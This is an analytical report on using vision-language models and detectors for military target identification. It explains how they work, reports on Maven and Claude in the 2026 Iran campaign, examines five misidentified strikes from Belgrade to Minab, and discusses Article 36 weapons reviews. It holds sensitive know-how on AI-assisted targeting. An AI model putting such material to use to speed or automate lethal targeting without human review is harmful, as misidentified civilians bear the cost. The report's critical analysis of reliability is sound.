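# Reliability requirements for vision-language models in military target identification

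## What vision-language models do in military image analysis

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and responds with text, labels or marked regions of the image. Given a satellite photograph and the question "How many armoured vehicles are parked north of the runway?", it can return a number, a sentence or boxes drawn on the picture. General-purpose VLMs came into wide use in the early 2020s, mostly for captioning photographs and answering questions about documents. Armed forces want them because drones and satellites collect far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International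 Studies (CSIS).

Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and labels military objects in sensor data, is much older than VLMs. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency for imagery intelligence, writes that ATR improved in small steps during the 1980s and 1990s but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Deep neural networks later made ATR faster and more accurate, and VLMs are now being introduced alongside them.

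### From an image to an approved target

Suppose a drone photographs a tree line with a tank parked under the branches. Detection means noticing that an object is there and locating it. Classification labels the object a tank. Identification determines which type of tank it is, or which particular vehicle. For general analysis, Pierson notes, "tank" or "truck" is often enough, but targeting requires distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90, two Soviet-designed models, because the difference has operational and legal consequences. Even the correct type may not show whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both field T-72s.

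Before a correctly identified object can be lawfully attacked, someone must judge whether it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Someone must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. A tank is usually easy to judge as a military objective, but the status of a warehouse or a pickup truck depends on how people are using it, which an overhead photograph may not show. A commander approves or refuses the strike only after this legal assessment.

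For planned strikes these judgements are spread over a large staff. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows a description by the journalist Shashank Joshi, gives the American sequence:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources, together with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
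3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircraft.

A label from an image enters at the second step, and everyone at later steps works from it. If nobody rechecks the image, the lawyer at step four bases their advice on the database entry alone. An outdated entry reportedly led to the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

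### Detectors with a fixed list of classes

Most ATR software of the last decade works from a closed list of classes. Developers choose the classes (tank, truck, launcher and so on), annotators draw boxes around thousands of examples, and training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and labels match the annotators'. The network is usually a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or gun barrels. In use, the network proposes regions likely to hold an object and gives each region one score per class. The software then discards boxes whose best score is below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the detectors in the main American system as convolutional networks of this sort.

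*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) points out that an object outside the closed list gets either a wrong label or none, and that adding a class means collecting labelled examples and retraining the whole model, which can take days or weeks even on a large computing cluster.

But the list also gives testers a natural and useful way to tabulate errors. They run the detector on images with known ground truth (independently established right answers) and fill in a grid with true classes down the side and the detector's labels across the top. The cell in the "truck" row and "launcher" column counts the trucks that the detector labelled as launchers. Twenty classes plus "background" make 441 cells, which is many but finite, so a reviewer can ask about any of them before the system goes into use.

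### Matching pictures to descriptions

Models that match images to text made it possible to identify objects without a closed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million images with their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, training moves the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs further apart. After training, the vectors for a picture of a tank and the words "a photo of a tank" are close together, even if nobody defined "tank" as a class.

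To classify an image, the user types some phrases. The model computes the similarity s_k between the image and each phrase k and converts the similarities into shares:

p(k) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the best match stands out. The probabilities add up to one across the phrases the user typed. If the model is given an image of a combine harvester and only the phrases "tank" and "truck", it will split the whole probability between those two. A high score for "tank" therefore means only that the image matches "tank" better than the other phrases, not that it shows a tank.

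CLIP scores a whole image. Open-vocabulary detectors apply the same kind of matching to individual regions, and the clearest published military example comes from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an American non-profit. In its system, described by Palladino and colleagues, a user with no technical training defines the target classes just before the software runs by typing a few descriptions, supplying a few example pictures, or both, and the model needs no retraining. In one demonstration image, the system has marked only the two medic trucks in a row of army trucks. This example matters because a small marking distinguishes the medic trucks, which the law of war protects, from the others.

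The laboratory tested the system on unexploded munitions lying on a runway, for a competition run by the US Office of Naval Research. Drones flew 8 to 10 metres above the tarmac, and the test set contained 410 munitions of six types in 21 layouts. Users described one type as a silver bomb that looks like a baseball. The underlying model had never trained on any of the six types, yet it reached an average F1 score of 0.69 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real objects it finds and labels correctly).

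Results varied widely around the average. For the baseball-like bomb, precision was 0.90 and recall 0.95. For the 155-millimetre artillery shell, every label was right, but recall was only 0.28. For a can-shaped submunition called the BLU-97, fewer than half of the labels were right. Palladino and colleagues attribute the shell's low recall to the difficulty of describing it, because it has few visible features apart from its shape and colour, and the words for those also fit other munitions. A different type sometimes blended into the runway, so the first stage of the detector drew no box and the description was never used. The tests took place on a flat and otherwise empty airstrip, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would identify tanks under trees. They do establish that classes defined in words can work, and that the wording is a source of error.

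Palladino and colleagues could still publish an error table because they chose six classes for the test. A soldier who types a seventh description in the field creates a class that nobody has tested. Rewording one of the six also changes its vector and possibly its error rate. The system is attractive because users are not limited to a fixed list of classes, but without that list, there is no fixed set for a test result to cover.

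### Models that answer in sentences

Generative VLMs, among them the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, go further and produce free text. Designs differ, but a common one works like this. Software cuts the image into square patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels, so that an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 576 of them. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes in information from the patches around it. A further small network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. The language model then receives one long sequence, image tokens followed by the tokens of the user's question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In symbols, the probability of an answer y to question q about image I is a product over its tokens:

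p(y | I, q) = Π_t p(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, I, q)

Image scale matters for targeting. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a five-metre car is about 17 pixels long, barely more than one patch. If the software shrinks a large scene to fit the model's input, the car may occupy only a fraction of a patch, so the user has to cut the scene into tiles first.

Each token a vision-language model generates depends on both the image and the preceding words. A model can produce "military trucks" partly because text about front lines often mentions them. The computation does not guarantee that the answer is based on the image. An answer is grounded when it is based on a part of the image that someone can check, and a confident statement about something the image does not show is a hallucination.

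Open-ended answers are also hard to score. If the ground truth is a BTR-80, a wheeled Russian troop carrier, and the model answers "an armoured vehicle, possibly a BMP", a tracked one, a tester must first decide whether that counts as right. Such answers don't fall into the fixed categories that a table of errors needs. Testers can supply those categories by making the model choose from a list, but the resulting score is only indirect evidence of how the model will do when an analyst asks an open question.

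### What is publicly known about current use

Much of the public discussion concerns Maven, a name that covers two American programmes with a common origin. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) continues that work. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), testimony to Congress by the agency's deputy director, describes NGA Maven as a platform for automatic object detection and data analysis with more than 30,000 active users and millions of detections. The testimony mentions computer vision but no language model.

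The Maven Smart System is a separate platform, built by the software company Palantir. It gathers intelligence from many sources onto one map, including the output of Maven's detectors. According to CSIS, a detected object appears on the screen in a yellow box, and the user can select it, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used the system to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Use grew quickly during Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that the number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000 and that the system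 had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

Language models joined the platform later. The main one has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, which Palantir began bringing to classified networks in late 2024. The tools that CSIS lists let users ask questions about documents, build assistants and automate small tasks. A former technology chief of NGA's Maven work also said that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Palantir has published examples in which a language model receives detections from outside software, answers questions about them and makes recommendations. In these examples the language model works from the detector's labels, not the pixels, so if the detector mislabels a bus as a launcher,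 the language model receives the word "launcher".

Accounts differ on what Claude did in the Iran campaign. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed Washington Post reporting that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), by a defence-industry analyst, says that Claude does not recommend targets directly or perform object detection in Maven, but serves as an interface connecting other modules. The analyst calls this picture of Maven "somewhat speculative". The two accounts may be compatible, since the Post described the output of the combined system.

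The head of US Central Command confirmed the use of AI tools in the fight against Iran and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he named no system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that generative AI use on Maven had peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day and that the platform can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran.

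Claude accepts images as well as text, so it could in principle examine a target photograph, but none of these accounts describes it doing so. The public record on VLMs themselves is limited. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described multimodal AI, which combines kinds of data such as pictures and text, as part of the agency's future phases. A brochure from the contractor Everforth ECS, *The NGA Maven Program* (2026), advertises the combination of imagery, radar, thermal and text data without naming a model. Draper's system had been demonstrated, and the laboratory was proposing it to military customers. The 13,000 targets are therefore evidence that detectors and language models are in heavy use, but not that a VLM can tell what is in a picture.

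Claude's place in Maven is now uncertain. According to CSIS, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of the model and insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September 2026, although a San Francisco judge had found a parallel designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

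### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out a distinction central to the debate over autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system gives information to a person who then decides. It may flag an object, forecast a movement or recommend a target. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision support can also shape target lists beforehand and damage assessment afterwards.

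An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The reliability of a decision-support system therefore depends partly on that person's checking, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight of the AI-enabled functions in the Iran campaign as unclear.

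A system's category also depends on more than its software. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. A VLM could also change category, since the model that labels images for an analyst might steer a drone if connected differently.

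A model that runs on board a drone would probably have to be small. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the most capable models will likely need computing power outside the drone, over links that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to run on board have narrower capabilities. Test results for a large model in a data centre would not carry over to the smaller model on the drone.

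## How military targets have been misidentified

A mislabelled image is only one of the errors that can put the wrong place or person on a target list. Five American attacks, on an embassy, a hospital, an aid worker's car, a van and a primary school, have left enough evidence to work out roughly where each mistake began. The failures fall into five kinds:

- Image: the sensor did not show what was there, or nobody noticed it.
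- Database: a stored record was wrong, out of date or missing.
- Interpretation: people saw an object correctly and misjudged its purpose, or misread what someone was doing.
- Location: the attackers had a real target in mind and looked for it in the wrong place.
- Communication: somebody held the correct information, and it did not reach the person deciding.

These cases can show how misidentifications happen, but they are not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs. The public has the details because China, a medical charity, a UN mission or journalists pressed for them. Nobody holds a public inquiry when an analyst fails to spot a target such as a launcher.

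### Right target, wrong building: Belgrade and Kunduz

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs landed where planned. The CIA had nominated the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency, whose real offices stood about 300 metres away.

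George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a committee of the House of Representatives that July. The CIA knew the directorate's street address but had no map that marked the building, so an officer estimated its position by comparing house numbers from one street to another, which led him to the embassy instead. Soldiers learn this technique to find the rough position of a distant point, and Tenet told the committee that it was wholly unsuitable for precision targeting.

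Reviewers then looked for conflicts with embassies and other protected buildings. They found none because the databases still listed the Chinese embassy's old address, although the embassy had moved in 1996 and American diplomats had visited the new site. Reviewers also confirmed that the coordinates on the target sheet matched a database entry, but this check was circular because the entry came from the same mistaken nomination. One intelligence officer suspected that the directorate was somewhere else and telephoned colleagues about it in the days before the attack, but no one stopped the mission.

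According to Tenet, satellite images showed no flag, seal or other sign of an embassy. A detector could reasonably have labelled the target "office building", and a "yes" from a VLM asked whether the image was consistent with a government headquarters would also have been reasonable. The reviewers lacked a current address for the embassy, which anyone who had visited it could have given them.

China has never accepted that the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was an accident. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, citing unnamed NATO sources, reported that the attack was deliberate. The American and British governments denied this. If the newspapers were right, the embassy was not misidentified, but no official inquiry has supported their account.

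On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from the side, shelled a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Its intended target was an Afghan intelligence compound, several hundred metres away, that the Taliban had captured. The hospital was a protected building, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had sent its coordinates to the American military on 29 September, as fighting spread through the city.

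General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, set out the military inquiry's findings that November, and US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, released a longer version in April 2016. Together they give this sequence:

1. The crew took off early, without the usual briefing and without the no-strike list that included the hospital.
2. During the flight the aircraft's electronic links failed, so the crew could not send video or receive messages with updated information.
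3. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles further out, where the sensors were less accurate. When they entered the compound's coordinates, the system pointed them to an open field.
4. They looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital. It roughly matched the description that troops on the ground, who could see neither site, passed to them by radio: a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate.
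5. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct compound. The crew kept to the description.
6. One minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

The aircraft began firing at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20, but headquarters did not realize the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. This timeline relies on the American military's own account, because the independent investigation MSF asked for never took place.

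Anyone who plans to define targets by typing descriptions should worry about step four. The crew searched by eye for the region that best fitted a phrase, and an open-vocabulary detector does the same with vectors. The hospital and the real target both fitted the description well, and a high score for one building is weak evidence that it is the target if the other would score about as high. Better image recognition might have identified the hospital from features that the crew overlooked, but this would have been difficult at night, through infrared sensors and from several miles away. A much simpler program would have caught the error at step six by computing the distance from the submitted coordinates to each entry on the no-strike list and raising an alarm if any distance was close to zero.

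### Ordinary movements taken for hostile ones: Kabul and Barisha

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later US analysts were looking for a second attacker. Based on intelligence reports, they expected a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They noticed one near a house they had linked to the Islamic State group, and drones followed it for about eight hours.

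The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. He picked up a laptop for the office, gave colleagues lifts and filled plastic containers with water to take home. The analysts saw a bag being handed over at an address they considered suspicious, and men loading heavy objects that they thought might be explosives. When Ahmadi parked in the courtyard at home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

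The Pentagon at first defended the strike, saying it had stopped an imminent attack. The New York Times then traced Ahmadi's day, partly from the aid office's security-camera footage, and on 17 September the military admitted that it had killed only civilians. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the attack and reported in November. He found execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. Among other things, he recommended placing someone in the strike cell to argue against the prevailing view.

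Almost everything the analysts saw had the right label: a white Corolla, a bag, men carrying containers. They went wrong in counting these observations as evidence. If evidence items E₁ to E_n are independent of one another, each multiplies the odds that a person is an attacker:

odds after = odds before × [P(E₁ | attacker) / P(E₁ | civilian)] × … × [P(E_n | attacker) / P(E_n | civilian)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts judge each of ten sightings to be twice as likely if the man is an attacker as if he is a civilian. If they treat the sightings as independent, the odds that he is an attacker rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a man loading containers looks suspicious mainly because he has already stopped at a suspicious house. If the last nine sightings would not be suspicious without the first, the true factor is about 2, and eight hours of video have added almost no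 evidence. A VLM that accurately captioned all ten scenes could make this error worse, because ten captions look like ten pieces of evidence.

The one visual error in the Kabul strike was missing a child. Said found that the video showed the child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he added that a viewer would have to be looking for it. Software that flagged people in the courtyard might have given the strike cell a reason to wait, but it would not have identified Ahmadi as an aid worker.

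The attack at Barisha, in north-western Syria, is less well documented, but it is the only one of the five in which reporting describes a detector picking out the object that US forces then hit. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a farm labourer named Barakat was about 300 metres away, riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Barakat told NPR that helicopters arrived and something hit them. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

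Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Shabibi reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Few people knew at the time that the software was in use there.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. According to NPR, it said the van had driven towards the raid and kept going after warning shots, which the crews took as hostile intent. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but, Shabibi writes, never released the results. It remains unclear whether the military still regards the three men as a threat, whether the men could have recognised the shots as a warning, what label the software attached to the van, and how much weight the commander gave that label.

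If Shabibi's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A table of errors would count the van as a true positive, in exactly the situation for which the military wanted a detector, when people are looking elsewhere. But the detection did not show whether the men inside were fighters. Nobody had been considering an attack on the van before the software flagged it, so a correct detection may have led to the deaths. A test that scores only whether "vehicle" was the right word would not reveal this danger.

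### An out-of-date record: Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168. There was still no final count in September, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, published by Gulf News.

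The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself. It ruled out both an errant missile and spillover from an attack on the neighboring compound, which belongs to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). American planners had therefore chosen the school building as a target, which raises the question of why they thought it was military.

The Iranian school hit in the attack stands less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and was inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also found an outdoor play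 area in publicly available Google Earth images from as early as 2017, nine years before the attack.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that US military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, EconoTimes reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account that an analyst noticed the change and flagged the school in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the systems that held the information were not connected. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database. These may be two descriptions of one event. Either way, the label was at least six years behind what government staff knew and about ten years behind the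 physical separation of the school.

CNN, in a report carried by the Californian television station KEYT, described a different failure. It reported that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would be enough if the only problem was an unread note. But if commanders saw a warning and overrode it, they might also have overridden one from a better model, and the remedy is a rule that blocks approval of any target with an expired record until someone has looked at a current image.

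Two further checks were weak or missing. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Such teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). The other check was comparing recent satellite images with older ones. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the new walls and entrance were visible in satellite images, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label without such a comparison. Software can make these comparisons, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

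Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". The UN mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly, according to text quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's report, and the State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility.

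The American government has not published its own findings. President Trump blamed Iran in the first days after the attack. In July, AP found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the results of the Pentagon's investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Investigators had reportedly submitted their work in April, but lawmakers quoted in a CNN story in Egypt Independent (2026) complained that Congress had not received it. By 23 October the Pentagon still had not announced a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Almost everything known about the database, the missed note and the bypassed warnings therefore comes from unnamed officials. Several news organisations obtained these officials' accounts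 separately, and the accounts agree on the main point, that the record was old, but the details are less certain.

### What part AI played at Minab

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or data-crunching programs had contributed. According to the newspaper, officials at first thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed a human error common in wartime. Semafor's sources said the same.

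According to EconoTimes's account of a later Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that the Maven Smart System had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

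These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The March officials were probably right that software did not create the false entry, which was years old, as no published evidence indicates that it did. But a system can also pass on a false entry, rank it near the top of a list and present it to people in a hurry, as Bloomberg's sources describe. An investigator who asked only whether the AI had made a mistake could miss this. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, so it would be surprising if the system had played no part in a strike on the first day.

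US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The figure gives a sense of how much checking there was to do, but not of how long anyone spent on the school, because staff had prepared many of the targets in advance and worked in parallel. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system built for that purpose can work as designed and still pass a school to the next stage. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

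Several facts about the software remain unestablished:

- Whether any model examined an image of the school. None of the published accounts describes a VLM or a detector doing so.
- Which part of Maven placed the site on the list, and whether it had access to the dates of the underlying records.
- Whether Claude was involved. Accounts of its role in the campaign differ, and Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.
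- Who approved the strike, and what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That was his own assessment, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm it.

Minab is fairly good evidence, as far as unnamed sources can be trusted, that a targeting system can speed up the use of a bad record, but it is weak evidence about how well AI interprets images.

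### Where better object recognition would have helped

In most of these cases, the attackers were wrong about an address, an occupation or an intention, which can seldom be determined from overhead images. The building in Belgrade, the car in Kabul and the van at Barisha were all plainly visible, and a perfect detector would have confirmed that they were a building, a car and a van.

Minab is the strongest case for using a VLM. A model could in principle find and describe the play area, the dividing wall and the separate street entrance, while a detector with a fixed list of military classes would ignore all three. Tests are needed to show how well current models do on images of this site. But an analyst had already noticed the change, and another tool may have too. A VLM would have helped only if its report had reached the target record or delayed the strike.

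The model's answer also depends heavily on the operator's prompt. If the prompt calls the site an IRGC naval facility and asks for a description, it repeats the database's mistake, so the model's agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct. The Belgrade review was circular in the same way. The answer is an independent check only if the operator gives the model a recent image, asks an open question about what the buildings are for, and withholds the database label until the model has answered.

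The table sorts the five attacks by failed step. The Barisha row depends on Barakat's account being true.

| Case | Failed step | Would better object recognition have helped? | Evidence that would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Location, then database; one officer's doubts also went unheeded | Very unlikely, since the images showed no sign of an embassy | A second, independent fix on the directorate's address; a current list of embassies |
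| Kunduz, 2015 | Location, then communication | Perhaps, if it could tell a hospital from other large buildings at night and at long range | The distance between the target's coordinates and each no-strike entry |
| Kabul, 2021 | Interpretation; in part image and communication | Only in spotting the child before the launch | The driver's name and employer; a reviewer arguing for an innocent explanation |
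| Barisha, 2019 | Interpretation | No, the software reportedly found a vehicle that people had missed | Information on who was in the van; the full video, with the timing of the warning shots |
| Minab, 2026 | Database and communication; reportedly also a decision to bypass warnings | Possibly, with a current image and a rule that a mismatch stops the strike | The date of the record; the 2019 note; a comparison of old and new satellite images |

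## Weapons reviews and AI that recommends targets

Most of the checks missing from those five attacks should have taken place in the hours or days before a strike. International law also requires a check much earlier, while an armed force is still developing or buying a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers usually call this a weapons review.

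If a VLM that recommends targets falls under Article 36, someone has to give a legal reviewer evidence of its reliability before soldiers start using it. Otherwise, the treaty requires no review, and the first legal scrutiny may come when a lawyer looks at an individual target.

### Who has to conduct a review

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but few seem to do what Article 36 requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries had a known review practice. Armed forces tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Buchan still concludes that many parties are probably in breach.

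The United States has not joined the treaty. It reviews weapons as a matter of Defense Department policy, and it told a UN expert group that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Proving such a rule requires showing that states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. That is hard when nearly every state has joined the treaty, since members may review weapons only because the treaty requires it. The practice of states outside the treaty is therefore stronger evidence. Only two of them, the United States and Israel, are known to review weapons, and Israel praises reviews without calling them a customary duty, so the case for a customary rule looks weak at present.

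A duty to review new weapons may also follow from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has joined. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, thinks this includes a duty to review new weapons. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks Article 1 requires a review before a system reaches the battlefield, but not during early study and development. He also thinks this review need only cover the law of war, whereas a review under Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the state. If Buchan is right, the United States would have to review any new means of warfare before fielding it, at least for compliance with the law of war.

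### Is a model that recommends targets a means of warfare?

In the usual legal sense, a weapon is an instrument for committing acts of violence against an adversary. A VLM that only produces text isn't one, so the dispute is mostly about whether it is a "means" of warfare, a term the Protocol does not define.

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher with the Asser Institute's project on military AI, describes two readings of "means and methods" in a post on the ICRC's blog. Lawyers long read the terms together, with "means" referring to a weapon's design and "methods" to its expected use. Under that reading, a VLM at an analyst's desk falls outside Article 36. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces, proposed a wider reading, in which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability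 of the force" that owns it. Mine-clearance vehicles are an example.

Buchan applies McClelland's definition to three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel picks out buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions of Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan nonetheless classes all three as means of warfare, because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect what Israel can attack. He excludes AI that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. He bases this distinction on a test from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), under which a surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process".

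The difficulty lies in the word "direct". A recommendation does nothing until a person acts on it, and if influence through a person counts as direct, a spreadsheet of coordinates might count too. Klonowska's post offers a way to stop the slide. She proposes four criteria for reviewing something that is not a weapon:

- Its use could lead to a breach of international law.
- It forms an integral part of critical decisions such as targeting.
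- It interprets or filters information before a person sees it, and does not merely display it.
- The armed force plans to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

Target-recognition software meets the third criterion, unlike a plain video feed. Any VLM also meets it, because each of its answers is an interpretation.

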